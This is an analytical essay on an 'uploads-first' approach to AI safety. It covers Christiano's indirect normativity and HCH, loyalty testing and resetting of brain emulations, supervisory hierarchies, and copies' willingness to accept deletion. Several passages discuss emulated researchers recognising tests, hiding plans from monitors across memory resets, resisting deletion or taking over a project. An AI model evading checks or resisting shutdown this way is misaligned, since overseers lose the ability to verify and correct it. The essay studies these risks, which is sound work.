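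It matters what the learned part of an emulation replaces and whether researchers can check it separately. They can compare a trained model's prediction of a protein's density with a measurement, but if a model determines how an upload changes over ten years, they have nothing to compare it with, because scanning has probably destroyed the original brain.

### Defining a goal by what a person would conclude

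If engineers train parts of a copy anyway, they might try to skip the scan. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson contrasted emulating an old program with watching what it does, guessing how it works and writing a new one.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed something like the second approach for people. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give an AI a precise goal without first having to say what people value. The construction has roughly six steps:

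1. Record what a person perceives and does, along with images of the person's brain activity.
2. Define H as the simplest program consistent with that record.
3. Define T as an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory.
4. Imagine that H works at T for as long as H likes.
5. Define U as the number that H eventually gives as output.
6. Build a real AI whose goal is to make U as large as possible.

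Nobody carries out steps 4 and 5, because no real computer could. They define a number, just as "the trillionth digit of pi" does before anybody has worked it out. The AI has to estimate how its actions affect U. Its actions can affect U because H could use T to simulate the AI, see what it does, and give a high number if H approves. Christiano argued in the original proposal that an AI that can reason as well as we can would know to avoid anything we suspect would be bad according to U, such as torturing people. An AI that couldn't work this out could still use people's understanding of each other, or ask them.

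In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter quoted this argument and suggested replacing the brain images with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that identifies the data but gives no practical way to recover it. With a long enough hash, the definition would still identify the same H. But an AI that couldn't reverse the hash would learn nothing about H from the definition, so a goal can be precise and still give the AI no guidance. The commenter also doubted that an AI could use people's understanding of each other before it had a usable model of a person, or that it would know what to ask.

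The proposal relies heavily on the third claim, since the record might cover a few weeks and H might deliberate for centuries. Commenters worried that a person in a box would go mad, give the wrong answer out of spite, or use an all-powerful computer for pleasure and never finish. Christiano said H could start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, but admitted that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter thought building such a community while keeping everyone's values from drifting was far too much for one person. A selfish H might also make the AI serve the imaginary community instead of the living one.

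In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange, Christiano argued that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observations quickly rule it out. Observations can rule out errors that affect what the person does while someone is recording, but not the slow errors in the learning rule G or errors about what the person would do with power they have never had.

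*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano, objected that his proposal hands the hard problem to a group of uploads. Christiano had already acknowledged this. With a catastrophe possibly close, it seemed sensible to him to leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". Uploads-first relies on the same reasoning, except that Christiano's researchers are imagined rather than real. He did not consider his proposal an adequate solution, only the first precise goal he knew of that wasn't obviously terrible.

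### A person who consults copies of themselves

In 2016 Christiano described a version that does not require centuries in a box. Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers his questions exactly as he would if he had the machine too. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

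In a finite version, let h₀(q) be Hugh's answer to question q without help, and let hₙ₊₁(q) be his answer when he can put questions to hₙ. If each Hugh asks ten questions and there are three levels of helpers, one answer takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 Hughs. Each might work for only an hour. None has to remember previous days or stay sane for a century, so an emulation that can't form lasting memories could fill the role. But Hugh must be able to divide every hard question into parts that someone can answer in an hour.

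In practice, the machine would predict Hugh imperfectly. If each of the 1,111 answers has an independent 0.1% chance of differing from the one Hugh would have given, the chance that all of them are faithful is about 33%. Many errors would do no harm, and Hugh could ask the same question twice. But one flawed model of Hugh produces every answer, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and asking again may produce the same mistake.

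Christiano hoped that HCH would reflect a person's enlightened judgment, but was unsure whether it could be as capable as the prediction system it uses. A cautious Hugh might refuse to rely on an argument he can't follow, which would make the result safer but less useful.

### Training an imitation on brain data

A 2025 proposal combines imitation with uploading. It starts from the observation that a faster copy of a person could be almost perfectly aligned with the original, and includes the conjecture that such copying may be nearly the only way to align a more intelligent agent with a less intelligent one. If so, many plans to make an AI learn what someone wants are slow ways of uploading that person.

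A system can predict a person without working like one. Predicting Hugh is usually harder than behaving like him, because a program that behaves like Hugh only has to do something he might do, while a program that predicts him has to estimate how likely each of his possible actions is. Training might therefore produce something more intelligent than Hugh that predicts him well but reaches its answers in its own way. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an alien actress, who must be cleverer than the character she plays.

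The 2025 proposal tries to remove the need for an actress. If Hugh's next action were certain given what the system knows, predicting him would be no harder than running a copy of him. So the system would receive detailed recordings from Hugh's brain during training. At first it could read a decision Hugh had just made directly from the recordings, so the trainers would give it older and older recordings until it had to compute the decision itself. They would also train it from scratch rather than from a large existing model, so that a failed imitation would probably not be much more intelligent than Hugh.

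The proposal's author thought the biggest obstacle was separating Hugh from his surroundings. If the system also has to predict what his visitors will say, it must model much more than Hugh. The system must also learn to imitate someone who is himself learning, which brings back the problem with G. A critic pointed out that machine learning has long generalised poorly to situations unlike its training data, and doubted that the plan had solved this problem. The author replied that generalisation was improving quickly in practice, and regarded the problem as ordinary engineering. Nobody has tested the scheme on a person.

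### Unfamiliar situations

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent a memory, while an emulation would either remember the event or say that it couldn't. People also misremember their childhoods, so a faithful emulation would sometimes be wrong too, but in the same way the person was.

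| | Faithful emulation | Emulation with learned parts | Learned imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | The person's own mechanisms | Some of them, with trained substitutes | Any mechanism that fits the records |
| Unrecorded memories | Present | Present if the scan captured them | Mostly missing or invented |
| Response to a new situation | One the person might give | Depends on which parts the situation uses | Depends on how the training generalises |
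| Change over years | As a person might change in that life | May depart slowly from the person | Uncertain unless the system has learned how the person learns |

Some theory supports imitation. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) includes an informal argument that an imitator should mostly act only as its human mentor would, because that is what it aims to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the first formal limits on an imitator's errors in a world that doesn't reset, where mistakes may be permanent. But trainers still have to show that a large neural network has learned the right person well enough for such results to apply.

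According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people it imitates. This is a serious limit for most uses of AI, but it matters less for an uploads-first project, which aims for ordinary human ability at high speed. A good imitation of a researcher could provide that too.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. This seems right for a crude emulation with a trained learning rule, which may be no more likely to have the person's values than a good imitation. The conclusion is less convincing for a faithful emulation, but a project might not be able to tell which kind it had built.

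An imitation has one practical advantage over a destructive scan because the person is still alive. Its builders can ask the person what they would do in a situation the records don't cover, and the imitation can ask too when it is unsure. But if the imitation runs at a hundred times human speed, it would wait nearly 17 subjective hours for an answer that takes the person ten minutes.

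## Loyalty and how it was to be tested and kept

Even a copy with all its original's values may not stay with the project. The work could take decades of subjective time, and on some days the copy would gain by cheating, leaving or secretly working for someone else. The original's record is only partial evidence of what the copy would do on those days, because the original lived among colleagues, police and courts that moved at the same speed as the original.

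Loyalty here means a lasting disposition to serve a given person, group or purpose, even when betrayal would be advantageous and might go unnoticed. John Kleinig's entry on loyalty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a broader working definition, in which a loyal person persists in an attachment they value for its own sake, even if doing so may harm their interests. Neither definition requires the person or cause to deserve loyalty. The narrower one is more useful to a project because testers can set up a situation where betrayal would be advantageous and seems safe, then see whether it happens.

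Loyalty differs from obedience. A copy that only obeys would also obey a thief who had stolen its file, while a loyal copy would refuse the thief, and might refuse an order from its own sponsor that would ruin the sponsor. *A Question of Loyalty*, a paper on military ethics, says that loyalty has a bad reputation because people associate it with blind obedience to authoritarian leaders. It describes a loyal friend as someone who puts the friend's needs above personal gain, comfort, and the demands of authority or morality. A project would want a copy that ignores personal gain, but a copy that puts its sponsor above morality is no safer than the sponsor.

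Sharing the sponsor's values isn't enough for loyalty either. A copy might want safe AI as much as its sponsor does, but take over the project because it thinks the sponsor is handling it badly. And someone who cares most about humanity will betray any sponsor who seems to threaten it. Loyalty also doesn't require shared values, since a civil servant can loyally serve a government she voted against.

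### Loyal to whom

An invented case shows how these can conflict. A company runs 200 copies of a researcher to check the design of a powerful AI. One copy finds a flaw that she thinks has a one in ten chance of killing a great many people. The director replies that repairs would take three months and a rival will launch next month, and orders her to tell nobody. She knows that the regulator will close the project and switch off all 200 copies if it hears of the flaw.

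| Her strongest loyalty | What she would probably do |
|---|---|
| The sponsor | Keep quiet and try to reduce the danger before the launch |
| The project's stated purpose | Refuse to approve the design and appeal to the board |
| Her copies | Keep quiet so that the regulator doesn't close the project |
| Humanity | Tell the regulator |

A copy loyal to the sponsor and a copy loyal to the other copies would both keep quiet, so testers can't use this case to tell them apart. The two would act differently if the company decided to delete half the copies to save money. Testers also have to decide which of these actions counts as betrayal. A sponsor who rejected every candidate willing to go to the regulator would remove the people most likely to protect everyone else.

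Running faster than humans could change whom a copy is attached to. Copies running at a hundred times human speed would see a director who visits weekly only about once every two subjective years, but they would see each other every day. Hanson (2014), in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, expected emulations to base their identity less on their individual personalities and more on belonging to a particular team. If so, the members of a safety team might become very loyal to the team itself.

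A copy may also feel loyal to the person it came from. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation would care substantially about its original, though the weakest form of the claim is only that it would care a little. After destructive scanning the original is gone, so any loyalty would have to pass to the original's family or unfinished work.

Kleinig's entry describes how subjects unhappy with a corrupt king distinguished loyalty to the crown from loyalty to the king himself, partly to avoid charges of treason. A project could likewise ask its copies to be loyal to a written charter instead of to the director. This would protect the charter from a bad director, but each copy would have to judge when the director had broken it, and a copy that wanted power could easily decide that the director had.

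### Astronauts, fanatics and paying customers

Before a project can test anyone's loyalty, it needs volunteers for a scan that would destroy their brains. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* imagined an "uploadonaut", one of a civilisation's best people, who goes through long mental and research training before a dangerous mission. Another commenter, who expected the volunteers to be fanatics, rejected the comparison with astronauts. An astronaut who survives goes home, the commenter argued, but an uploaded volunteer has certainly died physically and may wake with a damaged mind in a world with little to see or feel.

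Some people already pay for a related service. According to Fortune (2018), the start-up Nectome had 25 paying customers for a brain preservation procedure that its founders called "100% fatal". One was Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Harms, in *Nectome* (2026), objects to that description because the company takes people who are already dying. Oregon, where Nectome works, allows medical help to die only for patients with a prognosis of less than six months. Harms, who works on AI alignment at MIRI, bought two places and says that the obvious use for like-minded people is uploading to extend life.

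So at least one safety researcher has paid for a possible route to uploading. But Harms hasn't volunteered to give up healthy years, and if a project waited for such customers to die, many would be old and ill by then, some with damaged brains. They also sign up to live longer rather than to serve a project. People who upload to survive could be good colleagues, but they have more reason than most to resist being switched off and restarted.

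Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) studied who approves of uploading in *The dark path to eternal life*. They gave 1,007 English-speaking adults personality questionnaires and moral dilemmas. The participants then read about a scientist who copies his brain into a computer while his body falls limp, and rated whether he had acted wrongly and whether he deserved punishment. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, approved more. They were also more willing to harm one person to save several, and this willingness was itself associated with approval. Psychopathy did not predict approval, although the researchers had expected it to.

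That result is awkward for a project that relies on tests, because a skilled manipulator is more likely to pass them than someone who is merely callous and impulsive. But it is weak evidence about volunteers, because approving of a stranger's choice in a story is very different from making that choice oneself. A project would also choose only a few people, after years of acquaintance, so the average personality of those who approve matters less than whether any of them is suitable.

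The survey *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, also with 1,007 participants, found the least approval of mind uploading among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered. Earlier research had linked approval to fear of death. If volunteers resemble those who approve, a typical one may be motivated less by willingness to die for a cause than by a wish to escape death, like a customer of the brain-preservation company Nectome.

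A market would choose people to emulate differently than a safety project would. Hanson expects a whole economy of emulations to descend from a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, mostly chosen from the world's most productive, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. A safety project might need only a few dozen people and could turn down a brilliant candidate it didn't trust, unless it had to match a rival's output.

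### Shulman's tests

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how to produce emulations with motives that others could trust. Put in order, his suggestions make a procedure:

1. Choose someone for a mixture of ability, values and views about personal identity.
2. Emulate that person and save the state.
3. Start copies from the saved state and give them exhaustive psychological tests.
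4. Put copies in staged situations, and observe the emulation software directly.
5. If the results are good, start working copies from the same saved state.
6. Stop each working copy after a short time, before its values change, and replace it with a fresh one.

The last step ends a copy's life, or at least its day, and some people would mind this much less than others because of their views about identity.

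Some copies of an emulated researcher take the loyalty tests and others do the work. A working copy starts from a state in which the tests never happened, so it doesn't resent them and hasn't learned to recognise them. By comparison, an employer who tests a human's honesty with a planted wallet can do it once or twice before the employee notices, and the employee may resent it for years. The testers can also repeat a situation with one detail changed, such as a smaller bribe, to find the point at which the copy's behaviour changes.

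Such tests could put an upper limit on how often a copy would betray the project. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Shulman's, that testers stage 3,000 situations in which a copy could betray the project, and it never does. If p is the chance of betrayal in each situation, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the copy betrays the project less than about one time in a thousand in situations of this kind.

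If each trial takes a subjective hour, a single emulation running at a hundred times human speed could finish all 3,000 in 30 hours. But a bound of 0.1% would still allow an average of one betrayal a day in a project with a thousand copies, each facing one such temptation daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials, which would take the same emulation almost three and a half years, or a hundred emulations less than two weeks.

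The trials also have to differ from each other. Copies that start from the same state and meet the same situation will tend to do the same thing, so testers may learn little more from 3,000 repetitions of one bribe than from a few. For the same reason, real betrayals might come all at once if many copies receive the same offer. A trial also doesn't count if the copy recognises it as a test. If it recognises half of the 3,000, only 1,500 are left, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

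A loyalty test's result holds only for situations like those the testers staged. If a copy refuses 3,000 bribes, that is very little evidence of what it would do if it came to believe that its sponsor was about to cause a disaster, and even less evidence of how it would act with real power.

Direct inspection might cover some of what staged situations miss. Technicians can record every variable in an emulation, which nobody can do with a living brain. But engineers can build an emulation without understanding much of how it works, so they may be unable to read a disloyal thought even with a complete record of it. They could perhaps learn to read some of the record by asking copies to lie on some questions and tell the truth on others, then comparing the activity. A detector built this way would find lies like the ones the copies told on request. It would miss a copy that sincerely believes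 it is loyal but would change its mind under pressure, because that copy isn't lying.

The procedure preserves whatever loyalty the saved state has, good or bad. Shulman pointed out that copies of a single trusted saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, and that they could then uphold a liberal constitution or impose a permanent dictatorship.

Salamon put more emphasis on the jobs copies would have. She showed a picture of the Panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and called it a somewhat dystopian vision of how a structure can make people's behaviour more predictable than the people are. With emulations, a project could test someone, reset them, test them again, and then put them into "very careful roles". For example, a copy might receive a single proof and be able to send back only the number of the first faulty line. A disloyal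 copy in that role could approve a bad proof, but it couldn't recruit allies or send itself to another computer. Salamon thought that moral objections might prevent such arrangements. These restrictions would also be hard to apply to the researcher who has to decide which proofs are worth attempting.

### Resetting a researcher who needs months to think

If emulations ran at a hundred times human speed, an eight-hour session would take 4.8 minutes of calendar time. A project could run 300 sessions a day, one after another, each with a copy as rested and loyal as the first. But each copy would know only what the first knew at the start, plus whatever it had time to read.

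Shulman expected the greatest benefit from restarting copies in tasks that take less than about an hour. But a safety researcher may need six months to understand a problem well enough to contribute anything, which at this speed is less than two days of calendar time. The project can easily spare two days, but resetting the copy each evening would erase that understanding. If the project saves the copy instead, any change in its values during those months becomes part of the saved state, and every later copy inherits it.

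In June 2011, participants in an online discussion considered an extreme form of resetting. They imagined a "Gandhi-Einstein", a brilliant and ethical scientist who is reset to the original state every subjective hour and can pass on only a virtual book or library to the next version. One participant suggested a reset every subjective week, which would give the scientist more time to write things down without much risk to the scientist's personality. Another worried that the scientist might come to dislike the resets and hide a plan for ending them in the book.

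The plan would be hard to detect. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom described an official who wants to break a treaty despite regular lie detector tests. The official orders subordinates to cheat in secret, then has the memory of the order erased so as to pass the test honestly. A reset would erase an emulation's memory automatically. A copy whose values had shifted late in its session could leave instructions that looked like technical advice, and its successor would truthfully deny knowing of any plot.

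For longer jobs, Shulman proposed taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned what it needs, then starting further copies from it to do short parts of the task. A project could test each new snapshot as it tested the first. This is probably the best available compromise, but the tests would get weaker with time, because a copy that has spent six months in the laboratory knows more about what its tests look like than the original volunteer did. Some bad snapshots would also pass by luck. A snapshot that betrays the project once in a thousand trials has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials, so two or three out of fifty such snapshots would pass. If the project keeps making new snapshots until one passes, that snapshot may be loyal, but it may instead have been lucky or good at recognising tests.

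Even with better tests, a sponsor could still mishandle a copy that objects to the project. Suppose that after five months a copy concludes that the sponsor's whole approach is dangerous and refuses to keep helping. Its values may have drifted, or it may have discovered what the project exists to find out. A fresh copy from the original state would go back to work without complaint, and a sponsor under pressure could easily treat this as a repair. But if the sponsor resets every copy that reaches an unwelcome conclusion, it will never learn that the project should stop.

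### Adjusting motives and designing institutions

A project could also try to make its copies more loyal than their originals. Bostrom suggested giving emulations the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Drugs can already change people's motives to a limited extent. Researchers could develop better ones much faster with emulations, because they could reach any part of the simulated brain and run controlled experiments on copies.

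The notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book raised doubts about whether drugs could adjust an emulation precisely enough. A drug might make someone calmer or more trusting, but it is hard to imagine one that corrects a subtle mistake in what they think is good for humanity. If people could make such a drug, they would probably understand values well enough to have solved much of the problem already. A participant added that brains evolved to withstand the injuries and stresses animals usually meet, not the editing of one part while the rest is left alone. An adjusted copy would also need to retake all its tests, because the earlier results describe a different mind.

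Bostrom worried that ethical rules might slow experiments on emulations' motivation more than work on their abilities. Emulations could then become dangerously intelligent before anyone had learned to test or adjust their goals. The rules could also give the lead to less scrupulous teams. But if researchers relaxed the rules, they might seriously harm many emulated people.

He proposed institutions as an extra safeguard, mainly for emulations whose abilities a project wants to enhance. The project would enhance a small group first, and a panel of copies without the enhancement would study the results. The rest would get the enhancement only if the panel was satisfied that it hadn't corrupted anyone. Any corrupted copies would lose their part in important decisions, and they would be too few to take over. The panel would keep watching for several more rounds, since a flaw might take that long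 to show.

The same arrangement could help with long research, if one treats six months of learning as a kind of enhancement. Fresh copies of the original state could interview the experienced copy and report whether they still recognised themselves in it. They could judge well whether it had become cynical or secretive, but would be much worse at judging whether it was right to change its mind about the research, because they would need months of study to follow its reasons.

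In a stricter version, each layer of supervisors is half as large as the layer below and can record, pause, delete or restore the copies it oversees. A thousand workers would need 500 supervisors, who would need 250 of their own, and so on, so the arrangement at most doubles the number of copies. Bostrom compared it to a North Korean labour camp, and suggested using only volunteers who could withdraw at any time. The project would store those who withdrew and promise to restart them later in much better conditions. But if copies can withdraw, the project again depends on their loyalty, which the supervisors were supposed to secure.

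Bostrom was unsure how well any of this would work. Social scientists can't reliably predict revolutions among ordinary people, even with plenty of data. On the other hand, no government has been able to start with a population it had already tested, or try out its constitution on copies of its citizens.

### Hanson's objections to shared values

By October 2011, Hanson had replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman was treating a mind's values as something like a small file, which takes almost no space to store. Using the same file in different parts of a large system should then be no harder than using different ones. Hanson doubted that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot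 of work.

Hanson pointed out that the parts of a single brain share values more closely than the members of a family or a species do, and that people in a team or firm share them more closely than people in a nation. He argued that if sharing values were easy and very useful, we would expect to see more of it at large scales. He also doubted that coordination needs shared values as much as Shulman supposed, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

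He objected that resetting would limit the copies' skill. Brief copies of one central version can't adapt to different tasks. If the project lets them adapt, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and the project would innovate less.

Hanson thought that selecting for stronger loyalty would also have a drawback, because it would probably weaken some other ability, and he suggested mental agility. Genes and culture have long been shaping people to fit into loyal teams, and people are already good at it. If there were an easy way to make them more loyal without losing anything, it would probably have evolved already.

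Hanson thought most of the benefits Shulman described could be had more easily through property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it, including its starting resources and the end of its life once it could no longer pay for itself. This would still select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a project would need to select for devotion to a group.

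Much of this is aimed at Shulman's larger claim that groups of loyal copies might come to dominate the world, and it applies less to a laboratory. Hanson added that workers doing a similar range of tasks would naturally be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to coordinate on values, though he denied that this would extend to much larger scales. An uploads-first project needs perhaps a few hundred loyal researchers for a few calendar years, which is close to the scale at which he thought shared values could work.

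Shulman's side can also partly answer the question of specialisation. Bostrom suggested training copies of one talented person in different fields, so that one learns accounting and another electrical engineering. The copies would have different skills but the same underlying talents, and a project that wanted more variety could start from several people. The emulations must all be committed to the same goal, but they can share it without being copies of one person.

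But then the project has to keep checking that they still share it, and here Hanson's point about cost holds up. Suppose a project runs 20 specialists continuously at a hundred times human speed, and every six subjective months it puts a snapshot of each through 3,000 one-hour trials. In one calendar year it would need to test 4,000 snapshots, each for 30 calendar hours. That would keep about 14 more emulations busy all year, besides whoever invents the situations and plays the other parts. A rich project with a long lead could do this, but one whose rival is three months behind would be tempted to test less often.

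Contracts look weaker for a safety project than for the society Hanson had in mind. A contract restrains someone who expects a court to enforce it, and an emulated defendant running at a hundred times human speed would experience a year-long lawsuit as a century. Emulations could run courts at their own speed, but if a laboratory had the world's first few hundred uploads, no such courts would exist outside it.

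The loss of mental agility is harder to assess, because nobody has measured it. Shulman's procedure starts by choosing among people as they are, and some of them are both unusually loyal and very able, so a small project might avoid most of the loss. The loss would grow if the project kept selecting or adjusting its copies for greater loyalty. Safety researchers are useful largely because they notice when a plan is wrong and keep saying so to people who don't want to hear it, and testers who treat dissent as a warning sign would tend to remove them.

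## Self-sacrifice and whether copies would accept deletion

In the earlier example, testing the loyalty of 20 specialists takes 12 million one-hour trials in a calendar year. If each trial starts a fresh copy and ends with its deletion, the project deletes that many copies a year, in addition to the working copies it stops each evening. The project can't work this way if the copies object. A copy that dreads deletion has a reason to prolong its task, hide what it has learned or look for a way to escape, and testers would find it hard to tell fear from disloyalty.

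Shulman used "superorganism", a term biologists apply to ant colonies, for a group of related emulations that are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The members have separate minds and may disagree about many things. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that the only value they need to share is putting the group's needs, as its leaders state them, above their own lives.

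Shulman attributed much of a superorganism's advantage to its ability to copy and delete emulations freely. Starting a rested copy for every short task might multiply output severalfold. He expected larger gains from big experiments in education and enhancement, in which a group keeps the best copies as templates and deletes the rest to free up computers. Emulations that care mainly about themselves would have good reason to refuse to take part, because almost all the participants are deleted.

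### Why a person might accept deletion

Shulman thought some people already hold beliefs that would lead them to accept deletion. One such belief comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that "Relation R", rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 70 may remember almost nothing of being ten, but if each year of her life has strong links to the next, she is continuous with the girl she was. Relation R holds between an upload and its copy only if copying a file counts as the right kind of cause, and Parfit thought any cause might do.

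Suppose a copy works from nine to five, and the project then deletes it and starts another from the state saved at nine. The new copy has every memory and plan the old one had at nine, but nothing from the workday. Hanson thought some uploads would see this as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Shulman made the same comparison. The comparison is fairly good, because the drinker's thoughts from that night are also lost.

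But both copies start from the nine o'clock state, so the new one will not remember being the copy that worked until five. A copy that cares only about those who will remember being it would not see the new one as its successor. Shulman had a partial answer. Suppose A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about them equally. If B could give up an hour of life so that C gains two, A would want B to do it, but B will agree only if it cares about C. So even an upload that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to train them to care about each other.

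People can also believe that deletion is death and still accept it. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, might agree to deletion because the replacement would do more good.

These attitudes have different results as a copy gets older. Shulman did not work through the cases below, but his descriptions suggest likely answers.

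| The copy | Cares about Relation R | Devoted to a cause | Impartially concerned for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made this morning | Accepts the loss of a day | Accepts, because others can carry on | Accepts if a rested copy would do more good |
| A year old | May object to losing a year | Probably accepts, unless the year has brought new commitments | Accepts if its experience is worth less than the computing it uses |
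| Has unfinished work that no other copy shares | Objects to losing plans that exist nowhere else | Refuses if the cause needs the work | Refuses if the work is worth more than what a replacement would do |

Most people would consider losing a year to amnesia a serious injury, even if they didn't think of it as death. Because connectedness is a matter of degree, deletion changes gradually from an inconvenience into something worse as a copy keeps running. The project's managers could easily miss the change, because a copy running at a hundred times human speed lives through a year in less than four calendar days.

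Shulman's soldier accepts death on condition that someone else can take over, so unfinished work is a problem even for a copy who shares that attitude. Suppose she has spent three months on a proof and can't yet explain why she thinks it will succeed. Nobody else could take over from her. The project could answer most of her objection by paying to store her state and restarting her later. If the unfinished work were instead a novel she wrote in the evenings, she might give it up for the cause.

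The impartial copy is harder to predict, because she relies on her own estimate of how much good she would do if she kept running. If she thinks she has found a fatal flaw in the sponsor's design, she may resist deletion on the same principle that made her accept it the day before. Her resistance could be what humanity needs, but it means a sponsor can't count on her to accept deletion.

Copies can't take comfort in Relation R if the project closes and deletes everyone, because no one psychologically continuous with them would survive. A sponsor planning this would have to either use copies that accept death outright or keep a saved state of each person and promise to run it again.

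### What philosophers think about survival

Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers Survey to show that generous views of survival are common. The survey asked philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. The table gives the exact figures, as quoted by a reader of the online magazine Christ and Pop Culture. The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 philosophers and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

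| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The results for the two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments and its percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject. Even so, Shulman's evidence looks weaker than it did in 2010. In 2020, more philosophers answered "death" than "survival" for the teletransporter, and about twice as many answered "death" as "survival" for uploading.

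The survey questions also describe a less demanding case than the strategy requires. A traveller who steps out of a teletransporter remembers everything up to departure, but a copy started from this morning's state remembers nothing of its predecessor's day. Shulman acknowledged that the survey covered only a person's future "descendants", not copies that share an ancestor.

However, a project needs only a few people, and it can choose them. If a quarter of safety researchers hold this view, as a quarter of philosophers do, that is plenty. But an opinion about a thought experiment may change by the end of the workday, when the copy is enjoying its work and has a few minutes left. A project could check by asking copies at that point, which is one test of loyalty that requires no deception.

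### Competition and contracts

Shulman thought that competition would favour self-sacrifice even if few people were inclined to it at first. As in Hanson's forecast, copying would drive wages down until they barely covered hardware rent, so a small advantage in productivity would decide which emulations could pay it. To illustrate, suppose an hour's computing produces work worth $1.00 when it runs an emulation that insists on continuing, and $1.20 when it runs a superorganism's fresh copies. Superorganisms can then bid the rent up to almost $1.20, which the others cannot pay.

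Hanson had expected similar selection in 1994. Making some copies would be a gamble, since most would run out of money and lose their hardware but a few would earn a lot. People who saw that ending as like forgetting a party would take the gamble and multiply, while those who considered it death would refuse.

Shulman gave piracy as another reason. A group that spends heavily on improving its emulations has to earn the money back, but if the improved emulations copy themselves without limit, their wages fall and the profit disappears. Courts might struggle to prevent illegal copying when labour itself is the product. Members of a superorganism would limit their own copying because they want the group to profit.

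A government could ban such groups, but the ban might be expensive. Shulman considered economies that double within weeks. If two countries' economies started equal, and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. He concluded that superorganisms would probably predominate unless a "singleton" (Bostrom's word for a single decision-making order at the top level of the world) could control the competition.

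Hanson proposed instead that each copy agree in advance to the terms of its life, including its end once it could no longer earn enough to support itself. In his 1994 essay, he described an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is deciding whether to let someone pay for a copy of her. She estimates what the copy will earn and what its hardware will cost, and agrees if she thinks it would find its life worth living. The copy may start with some money or with a loan to repay. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, without anyone first having to make them devoted to a group.

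He also argued that a society of emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop copies of different people from stealing from or enslaving one another. Applying the same rights among copies of one person would then take little extra effort.

A superorganism's member agrees to stop, whereas a copy in Hanson's scheme may want very much to continue, but someone else owns its hardware and can evict it. The copy remembers agreeing to this as the lawyer, before it was copied, though it may have changed its mind since. If it had unfinished work, it could borrow money to buy more time, provided a lender expected the work to pay. This is a sensible way to ration computing in a market, but it suits a safety project badly, because a copy that had found a flaw in the sponsor's design would need a lender willing to fund unwelcome findings.

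The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that employers would offer contracts at all. He argued on Econlib (2016) that, apart from moral and legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much their workers can do. With emulations, an employer could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and seeing what they achieve. The employer could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it does less. Choosing docile people to copy would make a revolt unlikely.

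Caplan's point about docility weakens Hanson's warning that uploads treated as property might revolt. The same point applies to an uploads-first project, because a sponsor who selects people for their willingness to be deleted may also be selecting people who won't resist mistreatment.

Hanson thought emulations' lives would be tolerable, since even poor ones need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that Hanson had greatly overstated their quality of life. He wrote that parents whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would take no comfort in hearing that nearly everyone who lived more than a few centuries ago had the same fate.

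### Self-sacrifice for bad ends

Even if competition favours superorganisms, that is no reason to think they would be good. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom pointed out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody should call the result an improvement. He imagined a future in which the fittest workers do nothing but repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Such workers might be willing to die to achieve that improvement.

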